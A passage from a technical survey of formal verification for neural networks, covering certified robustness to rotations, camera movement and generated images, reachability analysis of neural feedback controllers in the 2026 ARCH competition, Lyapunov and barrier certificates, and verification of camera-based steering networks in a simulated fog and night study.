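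For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, both versions proved robustness for all 98 of the 100 test images that the network classified correctly. The time per image fell from 211 to 0.4 seconds. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, both proved robustness for 65 of the 74 correctly classified images, and the time fell from 2,390 to 7.6 seconds. DeepG ran on a CPU, so part of the speedup comes from the hardware.

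These results used pieces of one degree. With pieces of six degrees, Super-DeepG proved only 86 of the 100 digits. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several line segments per bound to enclose the rotated images more tightly, and it proved 91 with six-degree pieces too. But it took 28 seconds per image, so using simpler shapes and more pieces was faster and proved more digits.

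Yang and colleagues went further in this direction with FGV, a verifier that uses plain boxes and a very large number of pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained for this purpose, FGV proved 63% of images robust to rotations of up to 10 degrees, using 100,000 pieces and about a second per image. When Cohen and colleagues tried FGV on a network without that training, it proved only 23%, even with ten million pieces, while Super-DeepG proved 65% with twenty pieces. Cutting the range finely therefore doesn't fully make up for crude bounds unless the network's training also helps.

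### Camera movement

Rotating a flat image has the same effect as rolling the camera about its viewing direction. But when a camera moves forward or sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view. The original image doesn't contain enough information to compute the new one, so the verifier needs a three-dimensional model of the scene.

The MetaRoom benchmark projects dense clouds of measured points from indoor rooms onto a virtual camera to produce images of 32 by 56 pixels, which a network sorts into 20 kinds of object. It then moves the camera along an axis or turns it about one, and records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. The verifier receives only the resulting box, which has 5,376 dimensions, although a single number describes the movement.

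Kaulen and colleagues give typical radii of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees wide, a turn of 0.00025 degrees shifts the picture by about a four-thousandth of a pixel. One likely reason the radii are so small is that each pixel shows the nearest point in its direction, without interpolation, so its colour can jump when a different point becomes the nearest.

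These radii were chosen for a competition with time limits, so they don't establish the limit of what a verifier can do. Each rotation box covers 0.0005 degrees, so one degree requires 2,000 boxes, and by the same calculation one centimetre requires 500. Either number is feasible. But a camera on a vehicle can move in three directions and turn about three axes. At these radii, covering one centimetre in each direction and one degree about each axis would require $10^{18}$ boxes for a single scene.

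In a simulator, one can avoid the pixel box by describing the image as a function of the physical state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It divides the image into parts that move separately, such as the cart and the pole, and uses DeepG to bound the pixels of each part by linear functions of its position or angle. It then combines the parts into one image and passes the bounds through the controller with CROWN.

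Bounding a 100 by 100 pixel image took 4 to 26 seconds per time step. The method requires a known model of the physical system and a scene that separates neatly into moving parts. Estornell and colleagues note that extending the guarantee from simulation to the real world would need further proof.

### Generated images

A generative network can learn to produce the images that a road camera might take of the car ahead, a set for which nobody has a formula. Feeding its output into the network under test gives one larger network that takes the generator's inputs. The perturbation set is then a box or ball around the values of a few of these inputs, which researchers call latent variables when they have no fixed physical meaning.

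In the cGAN benchmark, the generator takes the distance to the car ahead and four latent variables that control the surroundings, and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The property requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing network uses the same construction.

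The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator that shears (slants) handwritten digits. The generator takes two inputs: the original digit, which stays fixed, and a code for the disturbance, which varies within a ball. The classifier must recognise every digit the generator can produce from these inputs. Shearing has an exact formula, so the benchmark mainly demonstrates a method for disturbances that don't have one.

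*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) applies generators to rotation and translation as well. Its generator is piecewise linear, so the images it produces form a chain of straight segments. Across 100 digits, its pixel ranges were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. This is an improvement only if the generator reproduces real rotations accurately, because otherwise some of the rotated images may lie outside the chain.

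### How many values vary, and how far

The number of free values and the size of the disturbance affect a proof differently.

| Disturbance | Values that vary | Set that the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Error in five measurements | 5 | Exact |
| Noise in a 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | Exact |
| Colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels, position known | 300 | Exact |
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | Exact |
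| Rotation | 1 | All rotated images, and others |
| Translation | 2 | All shifted images, and others |
| MetaRoom camera movement | 1 | A box with 5,376 sides |
| cGAN distance and surroundings | 5 | Only images the generator can draw |

A set with one free value can still be large. For the rotated digit, a single box covering all 110 degrees was useless, but splitting the range into 220 pieces of half a degree each took only 220 runs of DeepPoly. With pieces of this width, the running time grows in proportion to the range of angles.

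A pixel box has too many sides to be cut up this way. Halving 20 of them produces about a million boxes and leaves the other 150,508 at full length. If the bounds are too loose for a full pixel box, the verifier has to split neurons instead, or the engineer has to accept a smaller radius and thus a weaker claim.

The same problem gradually returns as parameters are added. For translation by up to one pixel in each direction, Cohen and colleagues cut both ranges into ten, which gives 100 pieces. Cutting four parameters this finely would give 10,000 pieces. Yang and colleagues combined scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness on CIFAR-10, with rotations of only one degree either way. The proof took 2.7 seconds per image, compared with 0.5 seconds for rotation alone over a range ten times as wide.

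### Scenes outside the set

A certificate for disturbances around a recorded image does not cover scenes that nobody recorded. For example, no small rotation or change in brightness turns an image of an empty lane into one of a child running into the road. This is the main objection to relying on local certificates for camera-based controllers.

The objection is weaker for controllers with few measurements, because their boxes can cover the whole input range instead of surrounding recorded inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark called cersyve, which consists of safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Its properties must hold over the entire bounded state space. A box of all possible camera images would consist almost entirely of noise, for which nobody can say what the right command is.

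One reply is to prove robustness frame by frame along a whole route, as researchers have done for a steering network over a recorded lap. This makes the claim broader and relevant to a real drive, but it still leaves gaps between frames. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and recording 30 frames per second moves 67 centimetres between frames, more than 30,000 times the range of one MetaRoom translation box. The proof also covers only the traffic and weather in that recording, plus whatever the chosen disturbances add.

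A generator can fill some of these gaps by producing images of scenes the camera never recorded, but Estornell and colleagues warn that sets from learned generators may not contain every real observation, and that the generators' accuracy is hard to determine. In the cGAN benchmark, both the images and the distance estimates come from networks, so a proof shows that the two networks agree, not that a real car at that distance would look like the generated one.

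A bound on the generator's error would resolve this. If every real image were within η of some generated image in each pixel, the engineer could add a pixel box of radius η to the generator's output, and the proof would cover the real images too. Kaulen and colleagues report no such bound for either benchmark. Engineers can measure the error on photographs kept out of training, but this gives only a statistical estimate for similar photographs. The added box would also let every pixel vary independently again. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the set would grow from five free values to 12,293, and the verifier could no longer cover it by cutting a few ranges into short pieces.

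## Controllers with few inputs in a feedback loop

A verifier can analyze a controller with few inputs in its feedback loop over several seconds of operation. For each moment, it computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in. The verifier must analyze the network again for each new command, and small errors in the bounds can build up until the set is too large to prove anything.

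### One control period

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe its motion with a differential equation. A digital controller measures the plant's state at regular intervals and holds each command constant until the next measurement. For each of these control periods, a closed-loop verifier repeats four steps:

1. Enclose all possible states at the start of the period in a shape such as a zonotope.
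2. Pass the shape through the network to bound the command.
3. Hold the command constant and solve the plant's equation over the period, for the whole set of states at once.
4. Check the requirement along the way, and use the final set as the start of the next period.

The cruise control benchmark has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controlled car obeys

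$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{a} = -2a + 2u - 0.0001v^2,$$

where a dot means a rate of change, u is the network's command and the last term is air drag. The lead car obeys the same equations but brakes with a constant command of −2. The gap between the cars starts at 79 to 100 metres, and for five seconds it must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the controlled car's speed.

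The set speed and the desired time gap are fixed, so only three of the network's five inputs vary in the first period: the gap, the car's own speed (30 to 30.2 metres per second) and the relative speed (1.8 to 2.2). Bounding the output of five layers of 20 neurons over such a small box takes very little computation.

The verifier then has to solve the plant's equation for a whole set of states. Most such equations have no exact solution, so many tools use a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the error. Without drag, the cruise control equation does have an exact solution, which makes the method easy to check. If the acceleration starts at $a_0$, then after t seconds it is

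$$a = u + (a_0 - u)\,e^{-2t}.$$

A Taylor model replaces the exponential with a polynomial such as $1 - 2t + 2t^2$. At the end of a 0.1-second control period the polynomial equals 0.82 and the exponential 0.8187, so

$$a = u + (a_0 - u)(0.82 + r), \qquad -0.0014 \le r \le 0.$$

In one period, the acceleration moves about 18% of the way towards the command. More terms in the polynomial make the error interval narrower, and JuliaReach uses terms up to fifth order in time for this benchmark. The verifier also bounds the polynomial over the whole period, because the gap must be safe between measurements too.

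This benchmark can be verified even with quite loose bounds. Using the equations above, we can work out by hand that the gap stays safe if the command never exceeds 0.8 metres per second squared, even if it stays at that value for the full five seconds. A verifier can therefore prove safety by showing that the command stays within this limit at all fifty evaluations, which is only possible if the bounds don't get much looser with every period.

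### How errors grow from one period to the next

Bounds get looser when the verifier forgets which command goes with which state. Consider a simplified car whose speed differs from the set speed by e. The controller commands an acceleration of −e, and the car responds immediately. After 0.1 seconds the difference is

$$e' = e - 0.1e = 0.9e,$$

so it shrinks by 10% in every period. A verifier that keeps only separate ranges knows that e lies between −r and r and that the command lies in the same range. It has to allow for a car that is already too fast and accelerates anyway, so it concludes that e′ may be as large as 1.1r. If e starts within 0.1 metres per second of zero, then after 50 periods it is really within 0.0005, but the computed range extends to 11.7 metres per second either way.

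Now suppose the verifier has a bound that depends on the state, and knows that the command is within δ of −e. The new radius is

$$r' = 0.9r + 0.1\delta.$$

This never exceeds the larger of r and δ, no matter how many periods the analysis covers. The controller corrects old errors in the computed set just as it corrects real speed errors, but only if the set represents how the command depends on the state.

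A reachable set can also grow because its shape doesn't fit the states. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. TORA, another of the competition's benchmarks, is a cart attached to a wall by a spring and steered by a rotating weight. If we ignore the weight's small push, the cart's position and speed move around a circle at one radian per second, so a square of possible states turns without changing size. If a verifier puts an upright box around the turned square after each one-second control period, the sides grow by a factor of

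$$\cos 1 + \sin 1 \approx 1.38$$

each time. Over the benchmark's 20 seconds, that makes them about 640 times as long. The starting range for the cart's position and speed extends 0.05 either side of its centre, so the final box would extend 32 either side, while the requirement only allows values between −2 and 2.

Shorter steps make this worse. With a new box every 0.1 seconds, the sides would grow more than 70-million-fold over the same 20 seconds.

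A zonotope avoids this growth because rotating it, like passing it through an affine layer, loses no precision. But real plants also bend sets, and verifiers sometimes have to merge generators, so even good tools produce some wrapping. They often reduce it by splitting the starting set into smaller boxes and following each one separately.

### Connecting the network to the plant

The four tools in the 2026 competition preserve the command's dependence on the state in different ways. CORA represents both states and commands with polynomial zonotopes that share noise symbols. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, computes linear bounds on the command in terms of the state and inserts them into the plant's Taylor model. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, turns the set into a single trajectory of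 a larger system whose variables describe the set's edges.

One could instead push a Taylor model forward through the network, layer by layer. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that this works badly because linear Taylor models add approximation error at every layer and higher-order ones take too much computation. CROWN's backward substitution accounts for the later layers and usually gives much tighter bounds.

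CROWN normally returns a lower and an upper bound with different slopes, which doesn't fit the format of a Taylor model. The paper therefore forces both bounds to have the same slope, which makes the command a linear function of the state plus an interval, like the −e ± δ of the simplified car. immrax imposes the same restriction when it tracks polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. This gives up some of the precision that CROWN gains by choosing the two slopes separately, but the simplified car suggests that the restriction is worthwhile, because losing the dependence on the state reduces precision far more than a slightly larger δ does.

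α,β-CROWN can also analyse a closed loop directly if time advances in discrete steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats the plant and the controller as one function, bounds the next state, and repeats. The command stays tied to the state within each step. But if only a box passes from one step to the next, the wrapping effect returns.

### The 2026 competition

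Sasaki and colleagues report on the eighth round of a friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers, held at the ARCH workshop. The four tools ran on the same server, with settings their developers chose for each of the 12 benchmarks. The organisers don't rank the tools.

All four tools proved the cruise control requirement. immrax took 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The table shows results on a selection of the benchmarks for the three tools that hold each command constant. A time means that the tool proved the requirement.

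| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
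| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result reported | Unknown |

Many of the longer times come from splitting the starting set into boxes. For TORA with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach split the set into 240 boxes and CROWN-Reach into 12. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach needed 72 boxes and CROWN-Reach 225, but CROWN-Reach was much faster because it processes boxes in parallel.

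The same three tools refuted two other requirements, one for a model airplane and one for the double pendulum's "more robust" controller. That controller has to meet a stricter limit than the "less robust" one, so the names don't indicate which controller meets its requirement. A simulation that breaks a requirement doesn't quite disprove it, because the simulator makes small numerical errors. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a reachable set around that simulation to confirm the violation.

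immrax's results are not directly comparable with the others because it assumes continuous feedback, in which the command changes at every instant instead of once per control period. This is a different system and can behave differently. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement, while immrax found a trajectory that violates it. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already traced differing results on the single pendulum and attitude control to this assumption. For attitude control, the 2026 results table lists a refutation by immrax, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

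The other tools also differ in smaller ways. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance that can take any value within a fixed range. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that varies over time.

### Collision avoidance with a pilot in the loop

VerticalCAS is harder to analyze because its command is one of nine advisories instead of a number. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so each advisory also determines which network the system uses next. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that all states in the set lead to the same advisory. If they led to different advisories, the analysis would have to follow several branches.

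The pilot's choices also create branches. Most advisories let the pilot choose among three accelerations, so ten one-second steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. The three tools that attempted the benchmark used a fixed rule instead, such as always choosing the middle acceleration, so their proofs don't cover every response a pilot might make.

The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the ten steps. With the middle acceleration, all three tools proved this requirement for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach also tried the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closest together, and the requirement then held only for the initial rate of 19.5.

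The refutations at the two higher rates don't reveal a fault in the networks, because no advisory could have met the requirement in every case. The other aircraft can start only 129 feet below, and at a descent rate of 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb the benchmark permits leaves a separation of 99.5 feet after two seconds. A violation also doesn't mean a collision, since the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they meet horizontally.

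### Where the tools reach their limits

The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables. At the start, the three positions and three velocities each range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the other six are fixed. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes.

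JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was a hundredth as wide, and that run took 10 seconds. Covering the original set with boxes of that size would take $10^{12}$ such runs, or about 300,000 years of computation. The shape of the reachable set seems to make a big difference, although the three tools also differ in many other ways.

The number of state variables is only part of what makes a benchmark hard. Spacecraft docking has four, and its plant equations are linear, but it remains unsolved. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that decreases as it approaches its target:

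$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}.$$

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this requirement, the only nonlinear one in the competition. The small safety margin may also contribute. In the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a 2% error in the reachable set is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds with the starting velocities halved, which lowers that speed to 0.198. CORA's reachable set grew explosively over the 40 seconds, although its simulations looked stable.

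In the CartPole benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds. The cart starts anywhere within 0.1 of the centre and must be within 0.001 of it after eight seconds. The computed range of positions therefore has to shrink to a hundredth of its original width over 400 control periods. CORA proved this only after cutting every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set's volume. No other tool reported a proof. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the analysis less precise.

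The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. No controller has more than 12 inputs or 6 outputs, except VerticalCAS, whose nine outputs only select a single advisory. None of the controllers reads a camera image. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they only have to analyse one evaluation, so the repeated interaction with the plant is probably a bigger obstacle than network size.

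Progress has also been slow. The 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the set of solved problems has barely changed. The main improvement is that JuliaReach is faster. For example, its time for the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes.

### Proving a certificate instead

A reachable set covers one starting set and a limited time. A Lyapunov function makes it possible to prove something about every starting state in a region, for all time, by checking a single step. It gives each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum. Let g(x) be the state one control period after x. If there is a fixed fraction κ with

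$$V(g(x)) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x)$$

throughout a region that the system cannot leave, then the system approaches the target from anywhere in that region. For the simplified car, $V = e^2$ works, because e shrinks to 0.9e and its square to 0.81 times its old value.

The region usually consists of all states where V is below some threshold ρ, which is rarely a box. α,β-CROWN works on boxes, so the tutorial rewrites the condition for a box B around the region. Every state x in B must satisfy one of two conditions:

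- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region.
- V decreases by at least the fraction κ, and the next state g(x) is still in B.

Without the first option, the verifier would have to prove that V decreases even in the corners of the box, where it may not. The second option also ensures that the system stays in the region, because V is below ρ and can only decrease.

The verifier treats the plant, the controller and V as a single function and propagates linear bounds back to the state, so it automatically tracks how the command depends on the state. The plant's equations often contain sines and products, which need linear bounds of their own. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, for example, their product is at most p and at least p + q − 1. These bounds are loose on large boxes, so α,β-CROWN splits the box into smaller ones and processes tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU.

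At the target, V is zero and cannot decrease, so there is no margin for error nearby. For continuous-time plants, the tutorial therefore leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof shows that the system enters this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

The same approach can cover disturbances such as sensor errors. Suppose the simplified car's speed measurement is wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second. The command is then within 0.5 of −e, and the new difference is at most

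$$0.9|e| + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

If |e| is at most 0.5, this is at most 0.5 too, so the car can never drift more than 0.5 from the set speed, even if the sensor error changes every period. For a real controller, the verifier adds the disturbance to the inputs and checks a similar inequality over all states and disturbances together.

A safety certificate, often called a barrier function, proves only that the system never leaves a safe set. Kaulen and colleagues describe two conditions for the certificates in the cersyve benchmark, which contains nine control tasks. Every state that the certificate labels safe must satisfy the task's constraints, and the controller must keep the system within those states. The benchmark combines the plant, the controller and the certificate into one network, so any ordinary neural network verifier can check both conditions in one query over the whole state space.

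The LSNC-ReLU benchmark does the same for Lyapunov stability, using a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. Its properties cover regions where the Lyapunov function V lies between two thresholds. To avoid trigonometric functions, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore holds for the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

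Checking a single step avoids both the wrapping effect and the build-up of errors over many periods. But it first requires a suitable function V, usually found by training another network alongside the controller. A common method searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data, but according to the tutorial, this often needs a specially designed starting point and may produce a certificate that is hard to verify. For the planar quadrotor, training directly on the verifier's bounds produced a model that was five times faster to verify. Even if the condition is false for one V, the controller may still be stable, since another V might work.

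The verifier also has to split up the whole region instead of following a narrow set of trajectories through it, and this splitting gets much harder with every added state variable. The stability proof by Zhou and colleagues took 22 hours for a quadrotor with only six state variables, while CORA followed the 12-variable quadrotor through five seconds of flight in 33 seconds. Reachability therefore looks like the better choice for a short manoeuvre from a known starting set, and a certificate looks better for a controller that must run indefinitely from many different states.

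## Camera-based steering networks

A camera-based steering network turns an image of the road into a steering command. Researchers have proved limits on how much small disturbances to a single image can change that command, and a 2026 study computed such limits along whole simulated laps. Proving that the car stays in its lane is harder, because no equation gives the image that a camera will take from each position on a road. The controllers in the previous section avoid this problem because they read quantities such as speed and distance, which follow directly from the state of the plant.

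### DAVE-2 and DroNet

Most of the networks in this work descend from DAVE-2, also known as PilotNet, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) of NVIDIA presented in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. DAVE-2 takes an image from one front-facing camera and returns a steering command, given as one divided by the turning radius. NVIDIA trained it on recordings of human drivers, of which it had collected about 72 hours. On a typical test drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

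DAVE-2 has nine layers: a normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It has about 250,000 parameters but 27 million connections, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. A verifier has to bound the neurons at all these positions, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify.

DroNet, a network that steers a drone, takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering angle and the probability of a collision. It consists of a convolutional layer, a pooling layer, three residual blocks (each of which adds its input to its output) and a fully connected layer. It has more than 475,000 neurons, according to *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The benchmark cruise controller, by comparison, has 100.

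### Proofs about single images

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used their tool Neurify to verify a reduced version of DAVE-2. The reduced network has 10,276 ReLUs and two convolutional layers instead of five, and it reads colour images of 100 by 100 pixels. They required that no disturbance move the steering angle by 30 degrees or more.

Neurify starts with parallel linear bounds like those of Fast-Lin and then uses branch and bound, starting with the neurons that most influence the output. The table shows results for ten random images, with an hour for each property and changes measured in 8-bit brightness steps.

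| Disturbance | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value changes by up to 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Each pixel value changes by up to 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Each pixel value changes by up to 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Each pixel value changes by up to 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Whole image brightens or darkens by up to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole image brightens or darkens by up to 70 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Whole image brightens or darkens by up to 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

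For every image tested, some pattern of pixel changes, each at most 3% of the brightness range, broke the 30-degree limit. The network tolerated much larger changes when every pixel changed by the same amount. Across these tests and others that varied the contrast or limited the total change, Neurify proved 80 properties, refuted 82 and ran out of time on 58.

Shriver and colleagues tried to verify a version of the full DAVE-2 design with 82,669 neurons. They let each pixel value change by at most 2 and required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the angle recorded in the test data, because they considered a 30-degree limit unrealistically loose. Neurify returned "unknown" for all ten properties, taking an average of 5.6 hours on each. They also wrote 20 properties for DroNet, half about steering and half about collisions. The exact verifier Planet could not finish checking any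 of them within 24 hours.

The researchers solved this by removing some layers and training the smaller network to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Removing two fully connected layers from DAVE-2 eliminated only 1.5% of the neurons, but Neurify then proved all ten properties, taking just under three hours for each. The mean squared difference between the two networks' steering outputs was 0.003, well below the researchers' limit of 0.01. The number of layers seems to have mattered much more here than the number of neurons.

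Reducing the network further made it faster to verify but a worse imitation of the original. A version with only 161 neurons took about 30 seconds per property to verify, but its mean squared difference from the original was 0.062. Shriver and colleagues tried 16 reduced networks, and three met the team's limits on both error and verification time.

The results for DroNet were weaker. Even after the researchers had removed most of the layers and shrunk the input to 10 by 10 pixels, Planet proved only one of the 20 properties, refuted two and ran out of time on the other 17. With another reduced version, DeepPoly proved eight properties, and the paper counts the other twelve as false. Some of those twelve may be true, because the test only checked whether DeepPoly's computed bounds exceeded the limit, which does not establish a violation.

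A proof about the smaller network doesn't carry over to the original, because two networks whose outputs are close on average can still differ greatly on some images. The smaller network therefore has to drive the car for the proof to apply.

### A simulated lap in fog and darkness

Fog or darkness alters the whole image far more visibly than changing each pixel by two brightness steps, which is barely noticeable. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) investigated whether fog, night or a low sun could push a car out of its lane. They mention one earlier evaluation of end-to-end driving, by Bernardeschi and colleagues, which covered imperceptible changes and gave probabilistic guarantees.

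The study used two roads in the driving simulator CARLA: a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network issued a steering command five times per second. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

A PilotNet-type network with about 107,000 ReLUs learned from an expert controller, and smaller networks were then trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Verification covered only the smaller networks, which have three convolutional and two fully connected layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. As in the 2019 study, extra layers made verification harder. A deeper network with the same number of neurons had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. Even the largest of these networks only steers, whereas current end-to-end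 driving policies are far larger and are trained to do perception and planning together.

### One number for the strength of the fog

At each of many positions along the road, the simulator rendered one image in clear conditions and another from exactly the same camera position in, for example, fog. The perturbation set consists of all blends of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

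The strength s is the only free variable, although it changes nearly every pixel. The verifier can also represent the set of blended images exactly because the blend is linear in s.

Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. The resulting images looked much like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to them. They also rejected a dataset that pairs real photographs taken in good and bad weather, because the photographs in each pair came from separate drives and so also differed in viewpoint. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element.

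Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a blend may not be an accurate picture of thinner fog. A result for s = 0.4 applies to that blend, but may not apply to any fog a car could meet.

The verifier, plain CROWN, bounded the steering command at each position separately on 16 pieces of the range of s. The refinements in α,β-CROWN mainly help with many free inputs or with splitting neurons, and this set has only one free value. Ghalan and colleagues tried optimising the slopes, which took much longer and tightened the bounds very little. The number of pieces mattered more. With four instead of 16, one of the bounds was 7% above the limit.

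### From a steering error to a lane departure

The limit on the steering error comes from the lane width. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side when the car is centred.

Suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant Δδ. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) then turns away from the lane direction at a rate of about vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vtΔδ/L, so it drifts sideways at v times that angle. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives a sideways distance of

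$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees in the angle of the road wheels uses up the car's 0.668-metre margin. The 2019 study's data are steering wheel angles, and the steering wheel of a typical car turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels, so the study's 10-degree limit is about equally strict.

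The time T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose T by finding the steering bias at which the simulated car began to leave the highway lane, rather than deriving it from the control loop. They then used the same value for the arterial road. The highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T.

The verifier checked one position for every eight control steps, or about every 14 metres. At each position p, it bounded $\Delta_p(s_p)$, the difference between the command on the blended image and the same network's command on the clear image. The requirement applies to the average over all P positions:

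$$\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le \delta_{\text{tol}} \quad \text{for all } s_1, \dots, s_P \in [0, 1],$$

where $\delta_{\text{tol}}$ corresponds to the 0.84 degrees. The researchers had first tested the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well, because an error in one frame hardly moves the car.

The strength can differ at every position. On the arterial road P is 133, so ten possible strengths per position would give $10^{133}$ combinations, as Ghalan and colleagues point out. These don't have to be checked one by one, because the strengths vary independently and the largest possible average is therefore the average of the largest values at each position. With 16 pieces per position, this takes 2,128 CROWN runs, which finish in a few minutes on one GPU.

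### What the bounds predicted

The researchers also drove three simulated laps for each network and condition. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the difference from the clear image is zero by definition.

| Road | Training | Condition | Simulated laps | Largest distance from lane centre | Bound within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | Yes |
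| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | No |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | No |
| Highway | All conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left lane | – | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left lane | – | No |
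| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left lane | – | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | All conditions | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Yes |

The bound agreed with the simulated laps in ten of the twelve cases, and no network with a bound inside the limit left its lane. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed. Both failures reflect real violations of the requirement. The researchers found strengths, different at each position, that push the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength applied to the whole road does this, and the simulator applies the same fog everywhere. The proof failed because the requirement covers combinations of strengths that no simulated lap contains.

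On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering bias exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. At full strength, the bias was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a check at full strength alone would have missed the failure.

But the laps were at full strength, and the car left its lane on every one, so the network's behavior at s = 0.41 cannot explain this. The criterion must be missing something, because the average at full strength wrongly predicted a safe drive. The researchers leave laps at the intermediate strengths to future work.

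The problem may be that the average covers the whole lap, while the limit is based on an error lasting 1.85 seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres. If the steering error were ten times the limit at ten of the 133 positions and zero elsewhere, the average would be only 0.75 of the limit, but the car could leave its lane within a second. Errors to the left on one stretch can also cancel errors to the right on another. CROWN gives a sound bound on the average steering bias, but the claim that an average below the limit keeps the car in its lane is based on simulation.

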